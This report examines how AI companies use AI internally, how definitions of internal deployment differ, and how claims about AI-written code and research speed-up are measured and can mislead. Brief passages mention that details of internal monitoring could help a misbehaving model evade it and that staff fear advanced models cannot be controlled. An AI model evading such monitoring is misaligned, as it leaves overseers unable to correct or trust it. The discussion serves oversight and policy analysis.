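# AI Companies' Internal Use of AI: Public Claims, Products on Sale and What Outsiders Can Check

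## What companies sell, what they use inside, and why outsiders see so little of the second

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop large AI models and sell access to them, mostly as chatbots, coding tools and services that other firms build into their own software. Inside these companies, engineers use AI to write and check code, and researchers use it to run experiments and produce training data. Some of that work goes into the next model. Executives often talk about this internal use and sometimes give figures. Anyone can buy the products and test them, but outsiders mostly have to trust what the companies say about how much their staff rely on AI and which models they use.

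Customers and investors rely on companies' claims about their internal use of AI when they make decisions. AI that helps to build AI also affects how quickly later models arrive and how carefully people check them, so governments and safety researchers want to know how far the practice has gone. The claims can mislead in either direction, because a company may exaggerate its use of AI to sell products and may say very little about a model it has not released.

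### Two definitions of internal deployment

The practice is usually called internal deployment, but writers disagree about what it covers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same wording but adds that the system must already be doing useful work rather than still being built. This definition excludes any model that customers can buy, however heavily the company's own staff use it.

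*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) rejects that restriction. It defines an internally deployed model as one that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's research, development work or operating infrastructure. The paper lists AI research, machine learning engineering, the generation of training data, model evaluation, safety research and the upkeep of core systems. Its definition applies whether or not the public can also use the model, on the grounds that outsiders have the same interest in how much autonomy the model has and what controls surround it.

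Both definitions leave something out. The exclusive one leaves out Anthropic's engineers working with Claude Code, a coding tool that Anthropic also sells, which is awkward for Kwon and Casper, because Claude Code is their opening example of internal deployment. Under this definition, a model also stops counting as internally deployed on the day it is released, even though staff keep using it as before. The definition can be partly defended by counting the prompts and databases attached to a model as part of the "AI system", as Stix and colleagues do. Claude Code connected to Anthropic's private code is then a system nobody outside has, even when the underlying model is on sale. Charnock and colleagues count models, so some of the dispute is about whether to count models or systems.

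The privileged-task definition leaves out internal work that has nothing to do with building AI. Kwon and Casper mention content moderation, the analysis of private user data and the tuning of what users see. One of their examples is Elon Musk's statement that the model Grok will read every post and watch every video, more than 100 million a day, to match users with content. The definition also leaves out ordinary office work and any finished model that sits unused on the company's servers. Charnock and colleagues would call such a model unreleased and study it separately. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, considers mere possession of a powerful model a risk in its essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, because someone could steal it.

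In the wide sense, internal deployment means making an AI system available for use inside the company that developed it, whether or not the public can also use it. This definition is the most practical for judging what companies claim, because a figure for AI-written code can easily mix released and unreleased models, and either narrower definition would exclude part of what the figure describes.

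### A different model, a different set-up, or more use

The claim that an AI company has better AI internally than it sells can mean several things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

When a company describes its own use of AI, it may mean a different model from the one it sells. Large models spend time inside the company before release, while staff test them, refine them and often start working with them. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before the public could use it. More recently, Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview widely during the later part of its development. The release gap is the interval between a model's arrival inside the company and its release. It can be measured in time or in capability, and the two need not change together. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster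 Dwarkesh Patel explains that when progress speeds up, the same number of months covers a larger difference in ability. If models improve by one step a month, a four-month gap is four steps, but if the pace doubles, it is eight.

A company's internal model may be the same model it sells, in a different configuration. Companies train the models they sell to refuse dangerous requests, and add filters. For research, they also keep "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that can read private code, write experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. With more computing power, a model can spend longer on each problem and may perform far better than its training alone would suggest. A company can also train a model on its own material. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that Google's engineers have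 had a coding assistant of this kind, "Gemini for Google", which is not available outside the company.

It is unclear how far the companies go with such set-ups. Stix and colleagues called their own account speculative and found no public evidence about the permissions that internal systems have. Kwon and Casper write more firmly, but much of their description covers what internal systems can receive rather than what they do receive.

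Or people may mean only that the company uses AI more. Staff can use a released model, the same one customers buy, for anything from a tenth of their code to nearly all of it. The number of users may range from fifty to several thousand, and engineers may read every line the model produces or none of it. The questions that Charnock and colleagues would ask developers suggest what a proper answer would contain. Does the AI usually run for seconds, minutes, hours or days before a human steers it? What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how? Roughly how many employees have access, and how senior are they?

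Suppose a company announces that its engineers work twice as fast with its AI, but a customer using the same product sees hardly any gain. The company may have a better model that it does not sell. It may use the same model, but with full access to the company's code and no tight limit on computing. Its staff may have reorganised their work around the tool, which the customer has not yet done. Or the announcement may be wrong. These cases look alike from outside. A secret model is the most dramatic explanation, but it is not obviously the most likely.

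### Why a product is visible and internal use is not

Once a company gives a model a name and a date and puts it on sale, anyone willing to pay can examine it without the company's cooperation. Users complain when it fails, researchers publish their own test scores, which may disagree with the company's, and journalists report both. Competitors also buy access, and they have a strong incentive to point out exaggerated advertising. Business customers need the software to behave the same way from week to week, which gives the company a reason to keep each version fairly stable, so people who test it separately are testing more or less the same thing.

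Kwon and Casper compare this with internal use and find that the whole chain is missing. An internal system has no launch date, and it can pass from experiment to daily reliance without a moment that an observer could identify. Its users are employees, who normally owe their employer confidentiality. Outside researchers cannot test it and competitors cannot buy it. Since no customer needs it to stay the same, staff can keep retraining it on company data, connect it to other systems and split it into variants for different jobs. An outsider who got a good look at it in January might know rather little about it by March. Information gets out only when the company chooses to release it. Regulators are not much better placed, as Kwon and Casper's analysis of the law shows.

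Companies are also less accountable for their internal uses of AI than for their products. When a fault in a product becomes public, companies often fix it, if only because people are watching. Internal choices get no such correction. Kwon and Casper add that these choices shape later products, since how a company uses AI in its own research this year helps determine what it can sell next year, and when.

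Their statement that internal deployment generates no signals is a little too strong. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news outlet Axios, draws on more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones. Mills also pointed to mathematical proofs that the companies had produced with unreleased models, and to the part such models played in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. But the company decides which proofs to show, and much of the rest comes out through accidents or employees acting on conscience, so the information that reaches outsiders is far from a representative sample.

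Outsiders can also infer that a company's staff have access to AI at least as capable as its best public model, since the company can use whatever it sells. They can't tell from the product whether staff also have more capable models, how capable those are, or how much staff use AI.

### Reasons to make large claims

A company that sells coding tools can promote them by pointing to how much its own engineers use them. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors from a financial data firm, repeats the company's figure that more than 80% of its production code goes through Claude and treats this as validation of the product. It also puts Claude Code's annual recurring revenue at $2.5 billion and its share of enterprise coding at 54%. There is nothing improper in this, but the figure on internal use is now part of the case for the company's value, which gives the company more reason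 to count generously.

Anthropic makes a larger version of the same claim to investors. It filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the core business plan in the prospectus as "closing the loop", which means having AI improve its successors. On his reading, the company also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not manage this. Having put such a plan before shareholders, management will want to show progress on it.

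The prospectus presents the same activity as a danger. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* quotes its warning that "our increasing use of AI systems to accelerate our own research and development" may push capabilities ahead of safety work. A warning that a company's models may improve too fast is also a claim that they improve fast, so a cautious investor might be wary of trusting it more because it looks like an admission against interest. Companies going public also commonly list many risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter remarks in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

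Recruitment probably works similarly, though the evidence is thinner. Researchers have reason to prefer an employer with the best tools, but a company cannot attract them with tools they have never heard of. AI Frontiers observes that very strict security might put off people used to Silicon Valley's open culture.

### Reasons to keep quiet

Companies decide separately whether to release a model and whether to publish information about it. Anthropic published detailed test results for Mythos before releasing it, so the public knew a good deal about a model it could not use.

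Companies have a commercial reason to hold back an AI system that can do some of the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive, because selling it would give competitors the same help. Stix and colleagues add that if the first company to build a sufficiently powerful system takes most of the market, exclusive use may be worth far more than income from today's sales. Patel notes that a public release also requires safety classifiers, interfaces, arrangements with cloud partners, legal work and extra training for tasks like making slide presentations, which matter to customers but hardly at all to AI research. He also expects companies to fear a backlash if each release threatens another group of jobs. These are plausible predictions based on incentives, but companies still earn large sums from releasing models, which gives them a reason to keep doing so.

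Many employees cite safety as the reason for keeping models internal. Mills's sources said that researchers had not found ways to control the most advanced models and that some staff wanted to keep future ones inside for good. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Patel goes further, arguing that a model a company does not trust with the public should not be building its successor either. He proposes a rule that no model may do so until the public has had it for at least 90 days. His argument is strong when the worry is the model's own conduct, because poor monitoring is a problem wherever the model runs. It is weaker when the worry is a stranger who wants help with a weapon. The company knows the employees who use its models, so a model can be too risky to release without being equally risky to use internally.

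Several of the reasons companies withhold information are good ones. A company's methods for building and evaluating models come from expensive research, and Kwon and Casper accept that companies have a legitimate interest in protecting them. Even a single figure could help rivals. If it showed a sudden shift of computing power towards internal work, they might infer that a new training run had begun, well before any release. Charnock and colleagues worry that rivals would respond by speeding up their own work, so withholding the figure could also benefit people outside the company.

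Security is the most serious of these reasons. A precise description of how a company monitors its AI would help an attacker evade the monitoring, and might help a misbehaving model do the same. AI Frontiers recounts that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took details of how its researchers design models. CBS News found warnings in Anthropic's prospectus about state-backed hackers and about people who might seek jobs there under a false identity. METR argues for much more openness than companies now offer, but concedes that transparency sometimes trades off against security and that keeping a model's existence secret gives the model some protection. It compares the problem to a newly found software flaw, which a responsible researcher reports without immediately publishing the details.

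These reasons justify less secrecy than companies might like. They are strong reasons to withhold the design of a safeguard, but much weaker reasons to withhold the proportion of code changes that a human reviews. They also justify withholding more from the public than from an inspector. Nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit their trial protocols to the regulator before testing begins, yet neither industry has given up its trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries, briefly delaying the release of sensitive facts, and giving regulators and auditors fuller accounts in confidence.

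Charnock and colleagues admit that no such arrangement can remove a company's fear that whoever reads the fuller account will find its practices inadequate. Disclosing that AI works for long stretches with little human oversight invites questions from regulators. METR has also raised the possibility, which Charnock and colleagues take seriously, that a duty to publish would discourage companies from examining themselves closely. Respectable reasons for confidentiality can overlap with a wish to avoid embarrassment, and an outsider who is refused information usually cannot tell which explains the refusal.

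A company can have both sets of motives at once. For example, it may round up the share of its code that AI writes and say nothing about the model that wrote it.

### What to ask of a claim

The 80% figure comes from Anthropic. PitchBook's note also gives it, but PitchBook did not measure anything, so the note is not independent evidence. Mills's account comes from people who know the internal debates and who mostly have worries of their own to convey.

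Figures for "production code" leave out the scripts that researchers run once and throw away, and code is only part of the work. A claim about a powerful unreleased model doesn't show how many employees use it, or for what.

Claims about internal use are also harder for outsiders to contradict than claims about products. Thousands of customers could notice if a company overstated what its product can do, but only the staff, and perhaps an outside reviewer with access to internal records, could notice if it overstated how much its staff use the product. Charnock and colleagues say that the contents of a report on internal models may be hard to verify without such access.

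Finally, false statements carry more risk for a company in some places than in others. Charnock and colleagues think that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in formal reports, because a written record can embarrass them later. That seems reasonable for documents with legal weight, but much less so for a remark on a podcast, which few people will check. A prospectus is among the riskiest places to make a false statement, because investors who lose money as a result can sue. Even so, the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

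## Public figures for the share of code written by AI

Executives who quantify their company's internal use of AI usually give the share of its code that AI writes. Published figures range from about a quarter to 100%, partly because the share has grown since 2024 and partly because the speakers counted different things.

Most of these claims began as remarks on earnings calls, in interviews or on social media, and few came with a written explanation of how the share was measured. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, made the earliest on an earnings call in October 2024. Goldman's Fortune article *The new CEO flex* (2025) collects the figures that large technology companies gave in the spring of 2025, and EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports Google's later ones. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written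 by AIs?* quotes what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said during 2025. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) carries an interview by the American broadcaster NPR with Boris Cherny, head of Anthropic's Claude Code unit. Nolan's *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (2026) has figures from Cherny, an Anthropic spokesperson and an OpenAI researcher.

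Anthropic has also put figures in writing. Its June 2026 paper, *When AI builds itself*, gives one for merged code. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports a higher one from the company's prospectus. Sostav's *96% инженеров «Яндекса» используют ИИ при написании кода* reports the newest figure, which comes from the Russian search company Yandex.

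| Date | Speaker | Claim | What the speaker counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Pichai, Google | About 25% | New code | Earnings call |
| March 2025 | Amodei, Anthropic | Forecast: AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | Not clear whose code | Redwood Research |
| April 2025 | Pichai, Google | Over 30% | Code at Google | Goldman |
| April 2025 | Satya Nadella, Microsoft | "Maybe" 20% to 30% | Microsoft's code | Goldman; Nolan |
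| September 2025 | Amodei, Anthropic | "70, 80, 90%" | "The code written at Anthropic" | Redwood Research |
| Autumn 2025 | Google | 50% | New code | EconoTimes |
| October 2025 | Amodei, Anthropic | 90% is "absolutely true", then "on many teams" | Not stated | Redwood Research |
| October 2025 | Cherny, Anthropic | "Most code", no percentage | Not stated | Michigan Public |
| January 2026 | Cherny, Anthropic | "Pretty much 100%" | Code across the company | Nolan |
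| January 2026 | Anthropic spokesperson | 70% to 90% | Code across the company | Nolan |
| January 2026 | "Roon", a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher | "100%" | The researcher's own code | Nolan |
| April 2026 | Pichai, Google | 75% | New code, subject to engineers' approval | EconoTimes |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | More than 80% | Lines merged to production and attributed to Claude | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | More than 90% | "Contributions" to the codebase | Business Standard |
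| November 2026 | Yandex | 90% | New lines created with AI's help | Sostav |

Google's figures are the easiest to compare over time because most of them describe a share of new code. They appear to show that share tripling in eighteen months, but Google may have changed how it counted during that period, as its engineers moved from tools that complete a line to tools that write whole files.

Later reports state Microsoft's figure with more certainty than Nadella did. He said "maybe", but Goldman reported 20% to 30% without that qualifier, and Nolan, in an article published nine months after the remark, reported about 30%. "Microsoft's code" could also mean all the code the company stores, including decades of old software. Saying that AI wrote this share of all stored code would be a far bigger claim than saying it wrote the same share of new code, and much less likely to be true.

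Anthropic's figures from January 2026 differ by source. Cherny had not written any code himself for over two months, and thought the rest of the company was at "pretty much 100%". The spokesperson put the company-wide figure at 70% to 90%, and Nolan gives about 90% for Claude Code, which Cherny's unit builds. In October 2025, the same month Amodei called 90% "absolutely true", Cherny had declined to give a percentage. He told NPR, in an interview that Michigan Public carries, that the company was "still working on the science" of a precise number.

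The OpenAI figure describes one researcher, who has stopped writing code. This shows that working this way is possible at OpenAI, but one case cannot be used to estimate the average there.

### Companies that declined to explain

In July 2025 Goldman asked Salesforce, Google and Microsoft how they had calculated their figures. All three declined to give any details, including how they defined the work that AI had done. Salesforce's claim was the loosest. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, had said that AI did up to 50% of all work in functions such as engineering and customer support, without explaining what a unit of work was. Google's 30% was narrower, but as Goldman points out, it could refer to code that the AI suggested, code that engineers committed, or code that went into production. Amazon would not tell NPR even what percentage of its software engineers regularly used AI tools.

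When a company announces a percentage to investors but won't define it, they can learn very little by comparing it with a rival's percentage or with the company's own a year later. The refusal doesn't show that the number is wrong. Cherny's answer suggests that at least one company had no settled method in late 2025, and others may not have had one either.

### How a company arrives at a percentage

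The share of code written by AI is the amount of AI-written code divided by the total amount of code. Companies have a good deal of freedom in deciding what counts toward both.

An autocompletion tool offers to finish a line or block as the engineer types, and the editor records each suggestion the engineer accepts. The company can then divide the number of accepted characters by the total number accepted or typed. This measures code at the moment it is written, so if an engineer accepts 200 characters and deletes half of them a minute later, all 200 still count as AI-written in a simple count. The company also has to decide how to treat text pasted from elsewhere, which the engineer didn't type and the tool didn't suggest.

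An engineer describes a task to an agent, which edits files, runs tests and submits a finished change. The agent can label the change, so the company can count its lines only after colleagues have reviewed and merged it, which excludes rejected work. But agents readily write long test files, comments and settings, and each of those lines counts as much as a line of difficult logic. Counting characters instead of lines would give a different figure, since a line may hold a single bracket or a long formula.

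Many lines of code are written by AI and then changed by a person, or the reverse, so the AI share depends on who gets the credit. If an agent writes a function of 40 lines and an engineer then rewrites 10 of them, AI is credited with 40 lines under a rule that counts the first writer and 30 under a rule that counts the last editor. The last-editor rule is easy to apply because the software that stores code already records who last changed each line, but it can give either people or AI too much credit. An engineer who corrects one misspelt word gets credit for a line that AI wrote, and an agent that tidies the spacing in an old file gets credit for thousands of lines that people wrote years ago.

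A looser rule counts any line in which AI had a part. Yandex's 90% is a share of new lines created "with the help of" AI, so it may include lines that engineers mostly wrote themselves. Surveys tend to use loose wording too. EconoTimes reports that in 2025 the software firm Sonar asked 1,149 people who write code or manage developers about AI's part in their work. On average, they estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they committed or contributed. These estimates rely on memory and judgement, so any comparison with Google's 50%, also for autumn 2025, needs a caveat.

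The reported share also depends on which teams are counted. Engineers who build coding tools tend to use them heavily, and a company can truthfully quote the share for the team that uses them most. A company-wide share counted in lines can also be well above the typical engineer's share, because anyone who runs several agents at once adds far more lines than a colleague who types.

A footnote in Anthropic's paper gives the fullest explanation of any of these figures. The "more than 80%" is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company considers this conservative because its attribution system misses some lines that Claude wrote, and because the lines not attributed to Claude include automatically generated code and other material that no human wrote by hand. For example, if 80 of every 100 merged lines were attributed to Claude and 8 of the rest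 came from ordinary code generators, Claude would have written 80 of the 92 lines written by a human or an AI, or 87%.

The footnote omits the size of the gaps and how Anthropic counts a line that both Claude and an engineer have edited. Both errors it lists would make the true share higher than the published one. It doesn't mention errors that would make the true share lower, such as crediting Claude with human code that it moved or reformatted, though these are at least as easy to imagine.

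### Merged code and one-off code

Including or excluding code that nobody merges can change the percentage more than any other choice. Suppose a company's engineers merge 500,000 lines in a month and AI wrote 250,000 of them. AI's share of merged code is 50%. In the same month, researchers had AI write another 2 million lines of scripts, which they ran once to draw a chart or move some files and never merged. If the company counts those scripts too, AI wrote 2.25 million of 2.5 million lines, or 90%.

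The jump depends on a ratio of four one-off lines to every merged line. With only 500,000 one-off lines, the share would be 75%. Outsiders don't know the real ratio at any AI company, but a high one would not be surprising, because AI makes throwaway scripts easy to write.

In a research company, a one-off script that runs an important experiment may matter more than most of the code engineers merge that week. Redwood Research accepts that a company could reasonably count such code if it made this clear. But most people who hear that AI writes 90% of a company's code probably picture the code that runs its products. In its footnote, Anthropic now explains that its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more included "scripts and experimental code", while its figure of more than 80% covers only merged lines.

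### What the extra lines are worth

To measure whether its engineers produce more than they used to, which a share cannot show, Anthropic counts lines of code. According to its paper, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines per engineer had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. They began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when it could work alone for longer. The paper's introduction uses a different baseline, 2021 to 2025, which is not quite equivalent because output was already climbing in 2025. The paper does not reconcile the two.

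Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, so 8x is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It also says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write. That removes one motive for padding, but AI may still use more lines than a person would for the same job.

The number of lines of code can grow much faster than the value of the work, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company's engineers used to write 100,000 lines a month by hand, and an AI line is worth a fifth of a human one. If the engineers keep writing as much and AI adds 400,000 lines, the total is 500,000 and AI's share is 80%. The AI lines are worth 80,000 human ones, so output is equivalent to 180,000 human lines, or 1.8 times the old level.

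If the engineers instead spend half their time instructing the AI and checking its work, they write only 50,000 lines, and AI adds 200,000. AI's share is again 80%, but with each AI line worth a fifth of a human line, output is 50,000 plus 40,000, or 0.9 times the old level. The company could announce the same 80% in both situations, although output fell in this one. To break even, it would need each AI line to be worth at least a quarter of a human line.

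The value of a fifth is an assumption made for the calculation, and nobody has published a measured one. Redwood Research similarly argues that AI lets people generate a lot of low-value code with little effort, which raises AI's share while adding little to output. It guessed in 2025 that even if AI really wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, engineers there would be less than twice as productive. A commenter on the post found that hard to believe and expected a gain of at least 4x. The commenter argued that engineers at good organisations remain responsible for what they merge, so the gain could be that small only if the quality of merged code had collapsed.

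The objection has some force, but well-written code can still be unimportant. According to Anthropic's paper, staff use Claude for work that otherwise would not have happened, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed tidying, and some of that work must have waited because it mattered less. Some of it still mattered a good deal. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The paper also reports that many Anthropic staff believe Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and had roughly caught up by mid-2026, though staff don't all agree. If they are right, a line of AI code became more valuable over those months, so no single estimate of its worth would hold for the whole period. Outside the AI companies, a Harvard study found that firms produced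 30% more lines of code after adopting agents but had no significant rise in releases, according to the summary in UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*.

### Amodei's 90% and Redwood Research's verdict

In March 2025 Amodei told an interviewer that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. He said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI was writing essentially all of it, with programmers still deciding what the software should do and how to design it.

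Benioff interviewed Amodei in October. Amodei brought up the forecast, said some people thought it had failed, and insisted that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies Anthropic works with. Benioff asked whether he meant the model was now writing 90% of all code at Anthropic. "On many teams," Amodei replied, "not uniformly." Several news articles reported the claim without that qualification.

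Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the claim a little over seven months after the forecast and concluded that the forecast had not come true. It generously took Amodei to be talking about Anthropic alone, not all professional programmers. Looking at lines merged into a codebase that other employees might use or that the company might deploy, it estimated that AI wrote around 90% of them on a minority of teams and "more like 50%" across the company. For all useful code, including scripts that staff ran once, Redwood thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, but hard to measure and very sensitive to what one included.

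Redwood's estimate leaves out code that models produce during training, and material that is really training data. It includes code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, as long as human employees sometimes do that kind of work. For example, a tool for viewing experiment results would count even if the company now builds far more of these tools than before.

Amodei's "many teams" and Redwood's "minority of teams" can both be true. If the teams at 90% produced a quarter of the merged lines, everyone else would need to average only about 37% for the company-wide share to be 50%. Limiting the 90% claim to "many teams" therefore matters a great deal. Redwood accepts that a close reader of the whole exchange could have formed a nearly correct picture, but objects that Amodei first endorsed the unqualified claim and never clearly withdrew it. His September remark that Claude wrote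 "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code had the same problem, since the forecast came true only if the figure was at the top of that range.

The 50% estimate is the weak point in the verdict. Redwood based it on Amodei's public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees, and published no calculation. Another employee had said at The Curve, a conference, that the figure was 90%, which Redwood came to regard as plainly false, presumably because of what it had heard in private. Readers can't check the private conversations, so they have to trust Redwood's informants and its judgement of them. Redwood also had a small stake in the verdict, because it had predicted that the forecast would fail. Its figure is an estimate rather than a measurement, but it is still better evidence than the interview because it comes with a definition.

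Redwood concluded that it would not put much trust in Amodei's offhand remarks, even on simple factual matters, unless something more official and precise backed them up. It was most wary where he had a reason to mislead, and here he had two, since a high number made his forecast look right and made AI progress look fast. It was willing to believe specific and precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, because "there are more mechanisms that prevent falsehoods" there. The post doesn't list those mechanisms, but they are probably that several people draft and check a system card, the wording stays on record, and people can more easily hold a company to a named document than to a sentence spoken on stage. Redwood asked Anthropic to publish the share of code written by AI in a document of that kind and explain how it had measured it.

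### What the 80% figure changed

Anthropic's paper of June 2026 did most of what Redwood had asked for. It has named authors, a definition and a footnote on method, and it lists the kinds of code the number leaves out, though it is not a system card. The press immediately shortened the claim, as in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, a headline that could easily suggest Claude is writing itself. But readers could now look up the definition, which they couldn't do with the interview.

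The footnote supports Redwood's explanation of the earlier confusion. Anthropic itself now separates a share of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experiments, from a lower share of merged lines. A listener in 2025 could not tell which one Amodei meant, and he may not have meant either in particular.

The paper gives no figure for October 2025, so it neither confirms nor refutes the 50% estimate. It reports that Claude's share was in the low single digits before February 2025 and above 80% in May 2026. A straight line between those points gives roughly 44% for October 2025. Adoption rarely follows a straight line, but the 50% estimate looks reasonable by comparison, and a company-wide share of 90% at that date would be hard to reconcile with the paper's figures.

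Amodei's forecast now looks many months too early, though not absurd. He had expected AI to reach the 90% mark by September 2025 at the latest. Redwood expected that to take nine to fifteen months from March 2025, which runs to June 2026. In May 2026, fourteen months in, Anthropic could attribute more than 80% of merged lines to Claude, and because its attribution has gaps, the true figure could be near 90%. Redwood's window was therefore about right or slightly early. Amodei also suggested that AI might be writing essentially all code after twelve months. That had not come true for merged code, unless most of the unattributed lines were Claude's or came from code generators. "Absolutely true" was still not an accurate description of the situation in October 2025.

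### The prospectus figures

The prospectus of October 2026 gives a higher figure with less explanation, stating that Claude wrote more than 90% of "contributions" to Anthropic's codebase in September. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the document does not define a contribution, which might be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The prospectus also does not disclose how much of Claude's code reaches production without human corrections, and it warns that several of its operating metrics come from internal systems and that no third party has verified them. Claude's share may well have risen between May and September, but the two figures can't show by how much, because they may count different units.

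The figure for volume rose far more steeply. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), which quotes the filing in translation, reports that the average daily volume of code per engineer in the three months to the end of September was more than 45 times the 2024 average. The figure in the June paper was 8x for the previous quarter. Part of the increase may be real. Business Standard reports that the value of Anthropic's internal Claude usage, at customer prices, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, so staff were certainly running much more AI.

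Part of the difference may be due to a change of measure. The June figure describes the "typical" engineer, while the prospectus figure is total volume divided by the number of engineers, an average that a few people running very large numbers of agents can raise considerably. If one engineer in ten produced 400 times the old volume and the other nine stayed at 8 times, the average would be about 47 times. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* rephrases the figure as what "the average Anthropic engineer" contributed, which could lead readers to picture an ordinary employee.

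The shares also look odd when combined with the volumes. If an engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times everything that engineer merged in 2024. If the volume is 45 times as large and Claude's share is 90%, the remainder is 4.5 times the 2024 total. Anthropic says its engineers spend less of their time writing code line by line and more of it directing and reviewing Claude's work, so they are unlikely to be typing four times as much as before.

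Both published figures are minimums, so Claude's real share may be well above 90%. If it is about 98%, the remainder would match what engineers merged in 2024. Alternatively, much of the remainder may be automatically generated material that neither Claude nor an engineer wrote, as the June footnote suggests. The prospectus may also use different units for contributions and volume, which would make the multiplication meaningless.

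## Measures of how much AI speeds up the companies' own research

A company can have AI write most of its code and still finish its research only a little sooner. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures that come closer to measuring research speed. They rated their models' work, polled staff, timed models on fixed tasks and added up the hours that agents run. The companies collected these data themselves, and in several cases a company's own model did the rating.

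### Anthropic's index of the work Claude "leads"

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, presents a prototype index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs, alongside figures on the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and graded the work on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

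In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, so Claude still worked under close direction on roughly two-thirds of the total. Anthropic found no area where Claude had reached AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. A model may rate another model's work too leniently, but leniency alone would not explain such a steep rise if the same model graded both months. The written record could also distort the result, because agents often leave long accounts of what they did and researchers may leave no record of problems they solve away from their desks.

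The share also depends on how much each task counts. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 tasks and people lead the other 74. If each of Claude's tasks would take a person two hours and each of the others takes ten, Claude leads 26% of the tasks but less than 7% of the hours.

The share can also rise because Claude takes on new work. If researchers carry on with 100 tasks as before, and Claude leads 35 extra ones that nobody would otherwise have attempted, it leads 35 of 135, or 26%, without saving anyone any time. The index is reasonable evidence that Claude's role grew quickly in six months, but it doesn't measure time.

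### Asking the staff

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. It asked how much they produced with the model compared with what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic reported in June that the median answer was around four times as much.

The wording avoids one source of overestimation by leaving out projects that staff took on only because AI had made them easy. Its baseline is no AI, so the answer doesn't measure how far ahead the staff were of customers, who also had AI.

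Anthropic expects the true gain in March was somewhat lower. It thinks many respondents may not have considered the definitions carefully, and it cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. It still considers the overall claim plausible and believes that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

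Self-reports can err in both directions. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the policy institute GovAI, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that people may overestimate how much a tool helps while it is new and underestimate it once they are used to it. Researchers may also stop counting a task as part of their job once AI has taken it over, and their survey answers then leave out the gain on that task.

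Anthropic has also used staff surveys to judge whether its models are becoming dangerous. For the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, it asked staff whether the model could completely automate a junior machine learning researcher. A company may well want staff to answer no to that question but report large productivity gains, so the sample and wording matter a good deal. METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions.

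### Claude as judge, and tests against the clock

Anthropic tracks how often Claude succeeds when staff use Claude Code. A Claude model judges each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. Anthropic notes that changes in workload can temporarily raise or lower the rate. Staff also learn which tasks suit Claude and may give it more of them, which could explain part of the rise.

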